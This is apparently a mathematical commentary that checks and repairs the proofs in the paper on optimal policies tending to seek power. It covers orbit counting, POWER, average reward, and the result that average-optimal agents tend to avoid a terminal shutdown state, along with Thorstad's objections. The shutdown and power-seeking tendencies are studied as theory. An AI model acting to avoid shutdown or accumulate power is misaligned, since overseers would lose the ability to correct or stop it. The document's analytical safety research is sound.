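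The relation also compares only two quantities at a time. Turner and colleagues point out that, for POWER, the orbit members that rank one state above a second need not be the ones that rank the second above a third. A chain of "for most" inequalities therefore does not show that most orbit members satisfy the whole chain.

### Permuting vectors and rewards together

If we permute a visit distribution and a reward function in the same way, the value stays the same:

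(φ·f)·(φ·r) = f·r

Both sides add up the same products in a different order. For example, let γ = 1/2 and r = (0, 3, 1, 2), in the state order (0, l, h, y). Going left is worth (1, 1, 0, 0)·(0, 3, 1, 2) = 3. After swapping l and h in both vectors, the value is (1, 0, 1, 0)·(0, 1, 3, 2) = 3. The swap turns a reward function that makes going left worth 3 into one that makes going right and staying in h worth 3.

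Lemma E.17 extends this to sets and distributions. If we draw a reward function, find the largest value in each of several finite sets of vectors, and apply some function to those maxima, the average result over draws does not change when we permute all the sets and the distribution together. This covers the probability that the best member of one set is at least as good as the best member of another, and also expected maxima, which the POWER results use.

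The printed proof changes variables in an integral and includes a determinant factor. This factor is unnecessary for a permuted distribution, but the determinant of a permutation matrix is 1 or −1, so multiplying by its absolute value doesn't change the integral.

### The counting step

By Lemma E.16, if a single permutation φ turns every orbit member that favours left into one that favours right, then no orbit has more members that favour left than members that favour right.

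The proof applies φ to all the members of an orbit that favour left. The results are in the same orbit, and by assumption they all favour right. They are all distinct because φ is invertible, so at least as many members of the orbit favour right as favour left.

The reason given in the printed proof for φ acting injectively is that φ "does not belong to the stabilizer", the group of permutations that leave a distribution unchanged. This condition isn't needed, because every permutation has an inverse and so acts as a bijection on every orbit. It can also be false, since every permutation is in the stabiliser if the rewards are independent and identically distributed. The lemma still holds in that case. If the orbit's only member favoured left, φ would map it to a member that favours right, but φ leaves it unchanged.

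The lemma needs a condition that its statement omits. It assumes that φ reverses the preference of every distribution in some collection, but the proof applies this to whole orbits, so the collection must include every permuted version of its members. Suppose it contained only the reward function that is 1 at l and 0 elsewhere. No member favours right, so the identity permutation satisfies the lemma's hypothesis with the actions exchanged, and the lemma would imply that right cannot be favoured more often than left. In the full orbit, however, two reward functions favour right and one favours left. The paper's results are unaffected because it uses the collections of all distributions and of all bounded distributions, which are both closed under permutation. Lemma E.29, which handles the limits at γ = 0 and γ = 1, states the condition explicitly.

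### Proposition 6.9, part 2

The result about keeping options open compares two actions in a state s. Part 1 concerns POWER, and part 2 concerns which action is optimal. In the example, s is state 0, left is the smaller option, and right is the larger one.

| Condition | In the example | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| The larger option's set contains a copy of the smaller option's set. | Swapping l and h carries the left-hand distribution to staying in h. | Right is optimal for most reward functions, in the weak sense. |
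| From s, the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking one of these two actions, or an action with the same transition probabilities. | l, h and y are reachable only by going left or right. | The copy cannot disturb a third option. |
| The larger set has a member outside the copy that is non-dominated in F(s). | Settling in y is such a member. | Left is not also optimal for most reward functions, when γ is strictly between 0 and 1. |

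The first two conditions are needed together for the weak conclusion. The third is optional and gives the strict part.

The involution must map s to itself, because it has to match visit distributions at every discount rate, and at γ = 0 every visit distribution from s is the vector with a 1 for s and 0 elsewhere.

For individual reward functions, the proof is short. Suppose left is optimal under R and right is not. Let V be the optimal value from s, so that every right-hand distribution is worth less than V under R. Now replace R with φ·R:

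- The best left-hand distribution was worth V under R. Its copy belongs to the right-hand set and is worth V under φ·R.
- The value of any left-hand distribution g under φ·R equals the value of φ·g under R, because applying φ twice changes nothing. Since φ·g is in the right-hand set, this value is less than V.
- A distribution from a third action visits none of the states that φ moves, so φ leaves it unchanged. It is worth the same under φ·R as under R, which is at most V.

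Right is now optimal and left is not. The counting step does the rest.

The third point requires φ to move only states that the two options visit. If φ also moves other states, we can replace it with a map that agrees with φ on the states that the smaller option's distributions visit and on their images, and fixes every other state. This map is still an involution and produces the same copy.

The paper trims φ differently, keeping it on every state reachable after either action and leaving all other states in place. The resulting map may not be a permutation. Suppose there were an unrelated state z, and φ swapped l with h and y with z. The trimmed map would then send both y and z to z. The proposition still holds, because the other way of trimming always works.

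### The argument for distributions

For a distribution D over reward functions, the paper compares probabilities written p_D(A ≥ C), meaning the chance that the best member of A is at least as good as the best member of C. The probability that left is optimal is p_D(A ≥ C), where A is the left-hand set and C is all of F(s). Lemma E.50 proves this translation from actions to sets, and its proof also contains the argument missing from Lemma E.37.

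By Lemma E.26, an option's chance of being best cannot fall when we remove some of its rivals, or when we then add those rivals to the option. Lemma E.27 combines this result with a permutation. The table shows the lemma's steps for the example, where D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so D equals its permuted version φ·D.

| Step | Event | Distribution | Probability | At γ = 1/2 |
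|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | going left is best of all three courses | D | 1/2 − γ/6 | 5/12 |
| remove settling in y | going left is at least as good as staying in h | D | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| swap l and h everywhere | staying in h is at least as good as going left | φ·D | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| return settling in y to the right-hand set | staying in h or settling in y is best of all three | φ·D | 1/2 + γ/6 | 7/12 |

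The probabilities never fall from one row to the next, so for any D, left's probability under D is at most right's probability under φ·D. The swap in the third row works because it exchanges the two remaining courses. If there were other rivals, φ would have to map the whole set of remaining distributions to itself, which is an explicit assumption of the lemma.

Lemma E.28 uses this inequality twice. Suppose left has a higher probability than right under D. Then

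left under φ·D ≤ right under D < left under D ≤ right under φ·D

The first inequality follows from applying Lemma E.27 to φ·D, since φ·φ·D = D. For example, if left had probability 0.7 and right had probability 0.3 under D, then left would have probability at most 0.3 and right at least 0.7 under φ·D. So φ reverses every preference for left, and the result follows from Lemma E.16.

The paper leaves a gap when it applies these lemmas to Proposition 6.9. It uses Lemma E.49, which covers only the members of the smaller option's set that are non-dominated in F(s), but states the conclusion for the whole set. That subset and the whole set can have different probabilities of being optimal. For example, the "gamble" action from the previous section has no non-dominated distributions in F(0), so its probability under the lemma would be 0, although gambling ties for optimal under some reward functions.

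We can close the gap by repeating the same steps with the whole set. The involution exchanges that set with its copy and fixes the distributions of third actions, so the swap still works. Someone checking only the weak conclusion can therefore skip removing dominated distributions.

The strict part requires non-domination. If rewards are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, a non-dominated member outside the copy has a positive probability of being the unique optimum. This makes at least one inequality in the chain strict, so right is more likely than left to be optimal. The orbit contains only this distribution, which favours right, so left cannot be optimal for most distributions.

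One such orbit is enough to disprove the converse. The proposition does not require right to win outright in every orbit, and in the 1 to 1 draw above it does not.

Two misprints could confuse readers who check these proofs line by line. The last line of the strict comparison in Lemma E.28 repeats A where it should have B. In Lemma E.49, the chain for γ between 0 and 1 ends with the smaller option's set where it should have the larger option's set.

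### Counting the 24 reward functions

If we leave out R(0), then at γ = 1/2 going left is worth R(l), staying in h is worth R(h), and settling in y is worth the average of R(h) and R(y). We can now count over the 24 ways of assigning the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the states.

| R(l) | Right wins | Left wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
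| Total | 13 | 9 | 2 |

The ties occur when l, h and y have rewards 2, 1 and 3, or 1, 0 and 2.

Swapping l and h sorts the 24 assignments into 12 pairs. In nine pairs, left and right win one assignment each. In two pairs, right wins one assignment and ties the other. Right wins both assignments in the remaining pair, where y has reward 3 and l and h have rewards 0 and 1. The nine even splits come from the copy, and right's lead of four comes from settling in y.

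The lead depends on the discount rate γ. If h has the smallest of the three rewards and y the largest, the better action changes from left to right as γ rises past (R(l) − R(h))/(R(y) − R(h)). Under any other order of the rewards, the better action stays the same for all γ strictly between 0 and 1.

| Discount rate | Right wins | Left wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
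| between 1/3 and 1/2 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| above 2/3 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

When γ is below 1/3, left and right tie on this orbit, even though right has a strictly larger set of options. Someone who checked only this orbit at a low discount rate might wrongly conclude that left is also optimal for most reward functions. The orbit with a reward of 1 on one state and 0 elsewhere rules this out, because right beats left on it by 2 to 1 at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

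With independent uniform rewards, the formula in the earlier table comes from the same orders. Right wins whenever R(h) > R(l), which has probability 1/2. Left wins whenever R(l) is the largest of the three, which has probability 1/3. In the remaining case, R(h) < R(l) < R(y), which has probability 1/6, R(l) is uniformly distributed between the other two. The fraction (R(l) − R(h))/(R(y) − R(h)) is therefore below γ with probability γ, and right wins with total probability

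1/2 + γ/6

This is about 0.58 at γ = 1/2 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9. Any other continuous distribution gives the six orders the same probabilities, provided the rewards are independent and identically distributed. Right's probability then stays between 1/2 and 2/3, but its exact value can change.

### When the permutation is not an involution

Suppose that left and right in some other environment are both lotteries over three terminal states, u, v and w.

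| Action | Probability of u | Probability of v | Probability of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| right | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The permutation that sends u to v, v to w and w to u turns the left-hand distribution into the right-hand one. It is the only permutation that does so, because the three probabilities are all different. It is a cycle of three states, so applying it twice does not return the states to where they started.

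If a reward function gives 1 to one state and 0 to the others, going left is better when the rewarded state is u or w, going right is better when it is v, and they tie when it is the starting state. Left is therefore better for two of these reward functions and right for only one, even though a permutation of the states maps the only future after going left into the set of futures after going right.

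The inverse cycle maps the right option back to the left one, so if any permutation could establish a copy, the theorem would apply in both directions and every orbit would have to favour left and right equally often. An involution gives each reward function a single partner, because applying it twice returns the original. The cycle doesn't pair them this way. Permuting the reward on u, which favours left, gives the reward on v, which favours right, but permuting the reward on w, which also favours left, gives the reward on u.

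A checker should therefore write the permutation as a list of swaps. If the only permutation that matches the two sets contains a longer cycle, the proposition does not apply.

### When the permutation disturbs a third option

The comparison between left and right still holds if a third action leads outside both branches. In the paper's larger environment, for example, the agent can also go straight from the start to a terminal state. The comparison holds here because the involution that matches the two branches maps that state to itself.

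We can add a third action, "detour", to state 0 of the four-state example. It leads to a new state d, from which the agent moves to h. The set for going right still contains a copy of the set for going left, so the first condition holds. The second condition fails because the agent can now reach h and y without going left or right.

Swapping l and h changes the detour's distributions. At γ = 1/2, taking the detour and then staying in h gives the distribution (1, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2), with states ordered (0, l, h, y, d). The swap turns this into (1, 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), which no policy produces because the detour doesn't lead to l.

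The conclusion can then also fail, as it does for the reward function below at γ = 1/2. The values exclude R(0), which is 5 in both rows.

| Rewards on l, h, y, d | Left | Right | Detour | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 5, 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.75 | left |
| 0, 4, 5, 5 (after the swap) | 0 | 4.5 | 4.75 | detour |

Left is no longer the best action, but the detour replaces it instead of right. The orbit of this reward function has 20 members. Left is optimal and right is not in 7 of them, and right is optimal and left is not in 6. Both are optimal in another 6, and only the detour is optimal in the last one. Left is therefore optimal for more of these reward functions than right is.

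A weaker claim still holds if we treat right and detour as one combined option, whose set of distributions still contains a copy of the left-hand set. If we remove everything in that option except the copy, only going left and staying in h remain. The swap exchanges these two, so Lemma E.28 applies. In this orbit, the combined option and left tie at 7 each, which the lemma allows. This result supports a claim about choosing either right or the detour, but not about right alone.

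A match can also fail when one branch reaches similar states a step later than the other. Some of these failures do not occur when reward is averaged over the long run.

### Whether the count says anything about real objectives

The theorem gives every member of an orbit equal weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice. Suppose a designer wants the agent to go left and, with probability 0.9, chooses one of the six assignments that give l a reward of 3. Left is then optimal with probability at least 0.9, even though right is better than left in 13 of the 24 assignments at γ = 1/2. The theorem still holds because the orbit of the designer's distribution also contains the version with l and h swapped, but it gives no reason to expect that version.

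Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this a main objection to using the theorem as evidence of danger from AI. He argues that an agent maximises its own values, and that the choices it would make under permuted values are "motivationally inert". To get a prediction, we would have to add the premise that the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values.

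Thorstad's example is a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean the first person was lucky to avoid those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions increases the number of permutations that favour a crime without making this person any more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects the same of a capable agent trained on reasonable if imperfect data. The theorem doesn't model training, so it can't show whether he is right.

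Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the environment is described. He replaces a single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, and the agent can also stay in any of its states, it contains a copy of every other branch, and entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Adding harmless states would then make agents safe. Replying that a sensible agent would value all these states alike means giving up the equal weighting that made shutdown look unattractive.

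The four-state example behaves in the same way. If the agent could also move from l to a new terminal state m, swapping l with h and m with y would exchange the two sets, so left and right would be optimal for equally many reward functions in every orbit. With a second new terminal state reachable from l, left would have the larger set and be optimal for most reward functions. This would be true even if l and both new states represented a switched-off machine with different readings on its clock.

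The blog post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* objects to counting orbit by orbit. In its view, "for most distributions" should mean with high probability under some broad prior over all reward distributions. Such a prior is hard to choose because the space of reward distributions is infinite-dimensional and has no counterpart of the uniform measure. The post proves that the set of distributions under which one state has more POWER than another is measurable, so a prior could assign it a probability. It then tries two priors and reports that neither gives an interesting result. One prior includes only distributions concentrated on a single reward function, which is drawn uniformly. For the choice between left and right, this prior would just give 1/2 + γ/6.

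The orbit count is more closely related to such a prior than the post suggests. Any prior over reward functions that treats all states alike is unchanged by permutation, so its orbit has one member. The theorem then implies that right is at least as likely to be optimal as left under any such prior, whether rewards are uniform, Gaussian or otherwise distributed. The disagreement is about whether a prior over an AI system's goals should treat all states alike. Thorstad's examples are reasons to think it should not, because designers and training both favour some states over others.

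Turner and colleagues accept part of this in their discussion section. They expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking "in the absence of prior information", but they count designers' efforts to specify a good one as such information. They reply that it may still be hard to find members of the orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't measure this difficulty. They also leave open whether an environment with a million suitable involutions has stronger incentives than one with a single involution.

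## Checking the case of long-run average reward

The discounted matching argument fails when one branch reaches similar states a step later than the other. A modified version of the four-state example shows this. In it, the agent cannot stay in h and must move to either y or a new state z, then stays in the state it chose forever. The table uses the state order (0, l, h, y, z).

| Course from state 0 | Visit distribution | Limit of (1−γ) times it as γ → 1 |
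|---|---|---|
| left, stay in l | (1, γ/(1−γ), 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| right, settle in y | (1, 0, γ, γ²/(1−γ), 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| right, settle in z | (1, 0, γ, 0, γ²/(1−γ)) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the left-hand distribution has two non-zero entries and each right-hand one has three. A permutation keeps the number of zeros the same, so it cannot turn the left-hand distribution into a right-hand one. In the limit, each vector has a single 1, and swapping l and y turns the left-hand vector into a right-hand one. Turner and colleagues say the symmetries behind their discounted results are hard to satisfy, and they prove a separate theorem for average reward that covers cases like this.

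The conclusion about discounted reward is false here. Left is better than right when R(l) > (1−γ)R(h) + γ max(R(y), R(z)). Assigning the rewards 0, 2, 3, 3 and 3 to the five states in every distinct order gives an orbit of 20 reward functions. At γ = 1/2, left is better for 9 of them, right is better for 7, and they tie for 4. At any other rate strictly between 0 and 1, replacing the 2 with a number between 3γ and 3 gives the same counts. If only average reward matters, right is better for 8 of the original 20, left is better for 2, and they tie for 10.

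### Recurrent state distributions

The recurrent state distribution of a policy from state s is the limit of (1−γ)f(γ) as γ approaches 1, where f is the policy's visit distribution. It gives the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. RSD(s) is the set of these limits over all stationary deterministic policies.

The limit of (1−γ)f(γ) as γ approaches 1 exists because every entry of f is a ratio of two polynomials in γ and lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). In lowest terms, the denominator of each entry therefore contains the factor 1−γ at most once. Multiplying by 1−γ cancels that factor if it is present, leaving a finite limit, and otherwise gives a product that tends to 0. The entries of (1−γ)f(γ) sum to 1 at every discount rate, so the entries of the limit do too.

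In the original example, going right and settling in y gives (1−γ, 0, γ(1−γ), γ²), which tends to (0, 0, 0, 1) as γ tends to 1. The single visits to 0 and h no longer count, and neither does the delay before the agent reaches y. Similarly, an agent that alternates between two states forever spends half its time in each, whichever it enters first. But the limit still depends on the probabilities of different endings. If going right leads to h with probability 0.8 and to l with probability 0.2, and the agent moves on from h to y, the limit is (0, 0.2, 0, 0.8).

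A policy is average-optimal for a reward function r if, from every state, its recurrent state distribution d maximizes d·r. This differs slightly from being optimal for all γ close to 1, which is how Turner and colleagues define optimality at γ = 1 elsewhere in the paper. In the original example, suppose l and y have reward 2 and h has reward 1. Going left is strictly better at every γ below 1, because going right loses a little reward in h. But both directions have a long-run average reward of 2, so both are average-optimal.

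A linear program can also find average-optimal policies, but Luo and Pappas assume in theirs that, under any given policy, every starting state leads to the same recurrent group of states. The example breaks this assumption because an agent that starts in l never reaches y.

### Counting in the original example

The original example has three recurrent state distributions from state 0, each putting all its weight on one of l, h and y. Right is average-optimal when h or y has the highest of the three rewards, and left is average-optimal when l does. The table counts the 24 ways of assigning the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3.

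| R(l) | Right wins | Left wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

With R(l) = 2, going left gives the higher average reward only when the reward of 3 is on state 0, where the agent cannot stay. The totals match the discounted count for γ above 2/3.

### The premises of Theorem 6.13

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, A and B (D′ and D in the paper). It has three premises:

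- A and B are both subsets of RSD(s) for the same starting state s.
- B contains a copy of A.
- No member of A or B shares a state with any non-dominated member of RSD(s) outside both sets.

A recurrent state distribution is now "non-dominated" if it is the only one that maximizes average reward for some reward function. By the theorem, for most reward distributions, B is at least as likely as A to contain the recurrent state distribution of an average-optimal policy.

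In the variant with z, A contains the distribution for l, and B contains those for y and z. Swapping l and y maps A to a copy inside B. There are no distributions outside A and B, so the third premise holds automatically.

The theorem requires the copy to be exact. If going right in this variant leads to l with probability 0.01, the right-hand distributions put 0.01 on l and 0.99 on y or z. The left-hand distribution puts 1 on l, so no permutation matches them. Going right is still better exactly when R(y) or R(z) exceeds R(l), so the conclusion holds even though the theorem no longer applies.

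The paper states the third premise in terms of orthogonal vectors. These vectors have no negative entries, so their dot product is zero exactly when they share no state. Members of A and B may overlap.

Without this premise the conclusion can fail. Suppose that left leads to l, right leads to y, and a third action leads to y or w with probability 1/2 each, with all three destinations terminal. Swapping l and y exchanges left and right, so without the third premise the theorem would imply that left and right are average-optimal under equally many of the 24 assignments of rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four states. But the third action can also lead to y, and left is average-optimal under 11 assignments while right is average-optimal under only 8. For example, when l, y and w have rewards 2, 0 and 3, left is best, but after the swap the third action is best instead of right.

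Turner and colleagues expect matches in spatially regular environments. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, swapping two room numbers matches the loops inside one room with those inside the other. A checker must also consider loops that pass through several rooms. If the robot can stand still anywhere, these loops are dominated, because standing in the most rewarding state on the loop is at least as good. If it cannot, some may be non-dominated and violate the third premise.

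### The proof

Let φ be the involution that carries A into B. As with Proposition 6.9, trimming φ as the paper does may not leave a permutation, so we keep φ's swaps only on the states that A and its copy in B visit.

The proof then follows the discounted argument. Suppose A contains a best distribution under a reward function R and B does not. Under φ·R, the copy of A's best member earns what the original earned under R, and every member of A earns less. By the third premise, non-dominated members outside both sets visit only states that φ fixes, so they earn the same as under R. At least one best distribution is always non-dominated, so under φ·R, B contains a best distribution and A does not. For reward distributions, the same chain of inequalities as in the discounted case shows that φ turns every distribution that favours A into one that favours B. Counting over each orbit completes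 the proof.

The paper reaches the same conclusion through Lemma E.28. It first replaces, without proof, the probability that some average-optimal policy produces a member of A with the probability that A contains a best vector from s. The repair used for Lemma E.37 also works here, with average reward in place of discounted value.

### A problem with the strict part

The theorem has a second part. If B has a non-dominated member outside the copy of A, it says that the opposite inequality does not hold for most distributions. This can fail when transitions are random. Suppose three actions lead from the start to these lotteries over two terminal states, u and v:

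| Set | Probability of u | Probability of v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Swapping u and v maps A's lottery to the first lottery in B. The second lottery in B is outside this copy of A, and it is non-dominated because it is uniquely best whenever R(u) > R(v). But A's lottery is uniquely best whenever R(v) > R(u). Swapping the two rewards therefore pairs each reward function that favours B with one that favours A, so every orbit favours A and B equally often and the opposite inequality does hold.

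The error comes from the strict part of Lemma E.26. Its proof shows that the extra member is sometimes uniquely best, but B gains from this only if the copy would otherwise have lost to A. In the table, whenever the 0.8 lottery is best, the copy already beats A.

The strict conclusion does hold if the extra member spends time in a state that neither A nor its copy visits, such as z in the earlier variant. Raising only that state's reward can then make B win through the extra member alone. The strict part of Proposition 6.9 relies on the same lemma, so a checker should confirm it directly. In the four-state example, right's probability of 1/2 + γ/6 confirms it.

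### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to 1-cycles, the states where an agent can remain. If the agent can reach two 1-cycles with certainty, then for most reward distributions, ending up somewhere other than the first is at least as likely to be average-optimal as staying in the first. In the proof, A contains only the first 1-cycle's distribution and B contains all the others. Swapping the two states gives the copy of A, and the third premise holds because A and B together contain every distribution. A third 1-cycle makes the result strict. Its distribution is non-dominated because rewarding only that state makes staying there uniquely best. Neither A nor its copy visits that state, so the problem with Lemma E.26 does not arise.

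The corollary concerns only where an agent stays. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle there forever, but they may still pass through. If shutdown is a terminal state, an agent that enters it can't leave, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid it altogether.

This conclusion requires another 1-cycle that the robot can reach with certainty. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down at every step, whatever it does, and the model uses the same terminal state for a broken robot and a switched-off one. Every policy then ends in that state with probability 1, so RSD(s) has a single member and the corollary does not apply. Every policy is average-optimal, including one that switches the robot off immediately.

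In the paper's Pac-Man example, going left leads to only one final screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes, so the result about destinations also applies to the first move. Different endings must be different states, as Filan's objection on AXRP showed, and at least one other final screen must be reachable with certainty. If the ghosts move randomly, the player may only be able to choose among lotteries over screens, and Theorem 6.13 then requires an exact match between those lotteries.

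A direct count bounds the strength of the tendency, which the corollary does not measure. If the agent can reach N different 1-cycles with certainty and all rewards are different, each of these 1-cycles has the highest reward of the N in exactly 1/N of the orbit, so staying there is average-optimal in at most 1/N of the orbit. In a later chapter of the thesis, Turner derives more general lower bounds on the strength of such tendencies.

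### POWER in the limit

POWER measures how much an agent can achieve from a state, on average over reward functions. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, it is

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the optimal value and subtracting R(s) leaves out the starting visit. As γ approaches 1, POWER tends to the expected value of the largest d·r among the members d of RSD(s) (Lemma E.51). In the original example, with independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it is 1/2 at l, where only one outcome is possible, and 2/3 at h, where the agent can choose the better of two.

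By Proposition 6.12, if RSD(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated members of RSD(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ at γ = 1 for most bounded reward distributions. The bound on rewards ensures that the expectations exist. The proposition does not require disjointness, because comparing the POWER of two states means comparing the best outcomes from each, and other options do not affect that comparison.

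The proof uses the involution φ to permute a reward distribution D. The expected best outcome from s′ under D equals that of its copy in RSD(s) under φ·D, so it is at most the expected best outcome from s under φ·D. The same holds with D and φ·D exchanged. Therefore, if s′ has more POWER than s under D, then s has more than s′ under φ·D, and counting over the orbit gives the result. The result is strict if RSD(s) has a non-dominated member outside the copy. The paper's argument for strictness is sound, because an outcome that is sometimes uniquely best raises the expected maximum.

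Comparing actions by POWER and by optimality can give different results at the same discount rate. In the variant with z, for every discount rate γ, POWER at l is the expected value of R(l), and POWER at h is the expected value of the larger of R(y) and R(z). Going right therefore leads to at least as much POWER for most bounded distributions at every γ. But going right isn't optimal for most reward functions at any γ strictly between 0 and 1, because the agent also has to collect the reward in h, which POWER at h leaves out.

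### From destinations to first actions

Theorem 6.13 compares destinations, so it gives a result about the first action only when that action determines which destinations remain available. Suppose that in the original example the agent could also move from l to h. The recurrent state distributions from 0 would be the same three, and ending up in h or y would still be average-optimal for 16 reward functions, compared with 8 for l. But going left would now be average-optimal for all 24 reward functions, since the agent could reach any of the three destinations from l, while going right would be average-optimal for only 16.

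The answer reverses again for an agent that discounts slightly. If h or y has the highest reward, such an agent goes right to avoid the detour through l. With independent uniform rewards, as γ approaches 1, the probability of being optimal approaches 1/3 for left and 2/3 for right. POWER approaches 3/4 at l and 2/3 at h, so left leads to more POWER but is less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues report the same four numbers for an environment of their own, which they use to show that it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER.

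An irreversible fork avoids this problem. If two actions lead to separate sets of recurrent state distributions, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, the theorem favours the action leading to the larger set as well as its destinations. A checker must still apply the third premise to any other actions at the fork. Two actions can share destinations if we group them in the comparison. In the earlier variant where a detour leads to h through d, the theorem favours ending in h or y over ending in l, but it cannot distinguish going right from taking the detour.

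### Discount rates near 1

For a single reward function, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, and those policies are average-optimal. So in the variant with z, if all five states have different rewards, right is better in 80 of the 120 assignments and left is better in 40 once γ is high enough for that orbit. The γ required depends on the rewards, and no single γ below 1 works for every orbit, because some orbits have a middle reward between 3γ and 3.

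Turner and colleagues prove in Lemma 5.3 that POWER changes continuously with γ up to and including γ = 1. Therefore, if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 under a given distribution, it also does for γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the distribution, so this result does not give one discount rate for every orbit either.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" leaves the connection between average-optimality and optimality for γ near 1 to future work. Its discussion section conjectures that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but Theorem 6.13 does not prove this. Anyone who wants a result for a particular discount rate below 1 has to use the discounted theorem or calculate the optimal actions directly.
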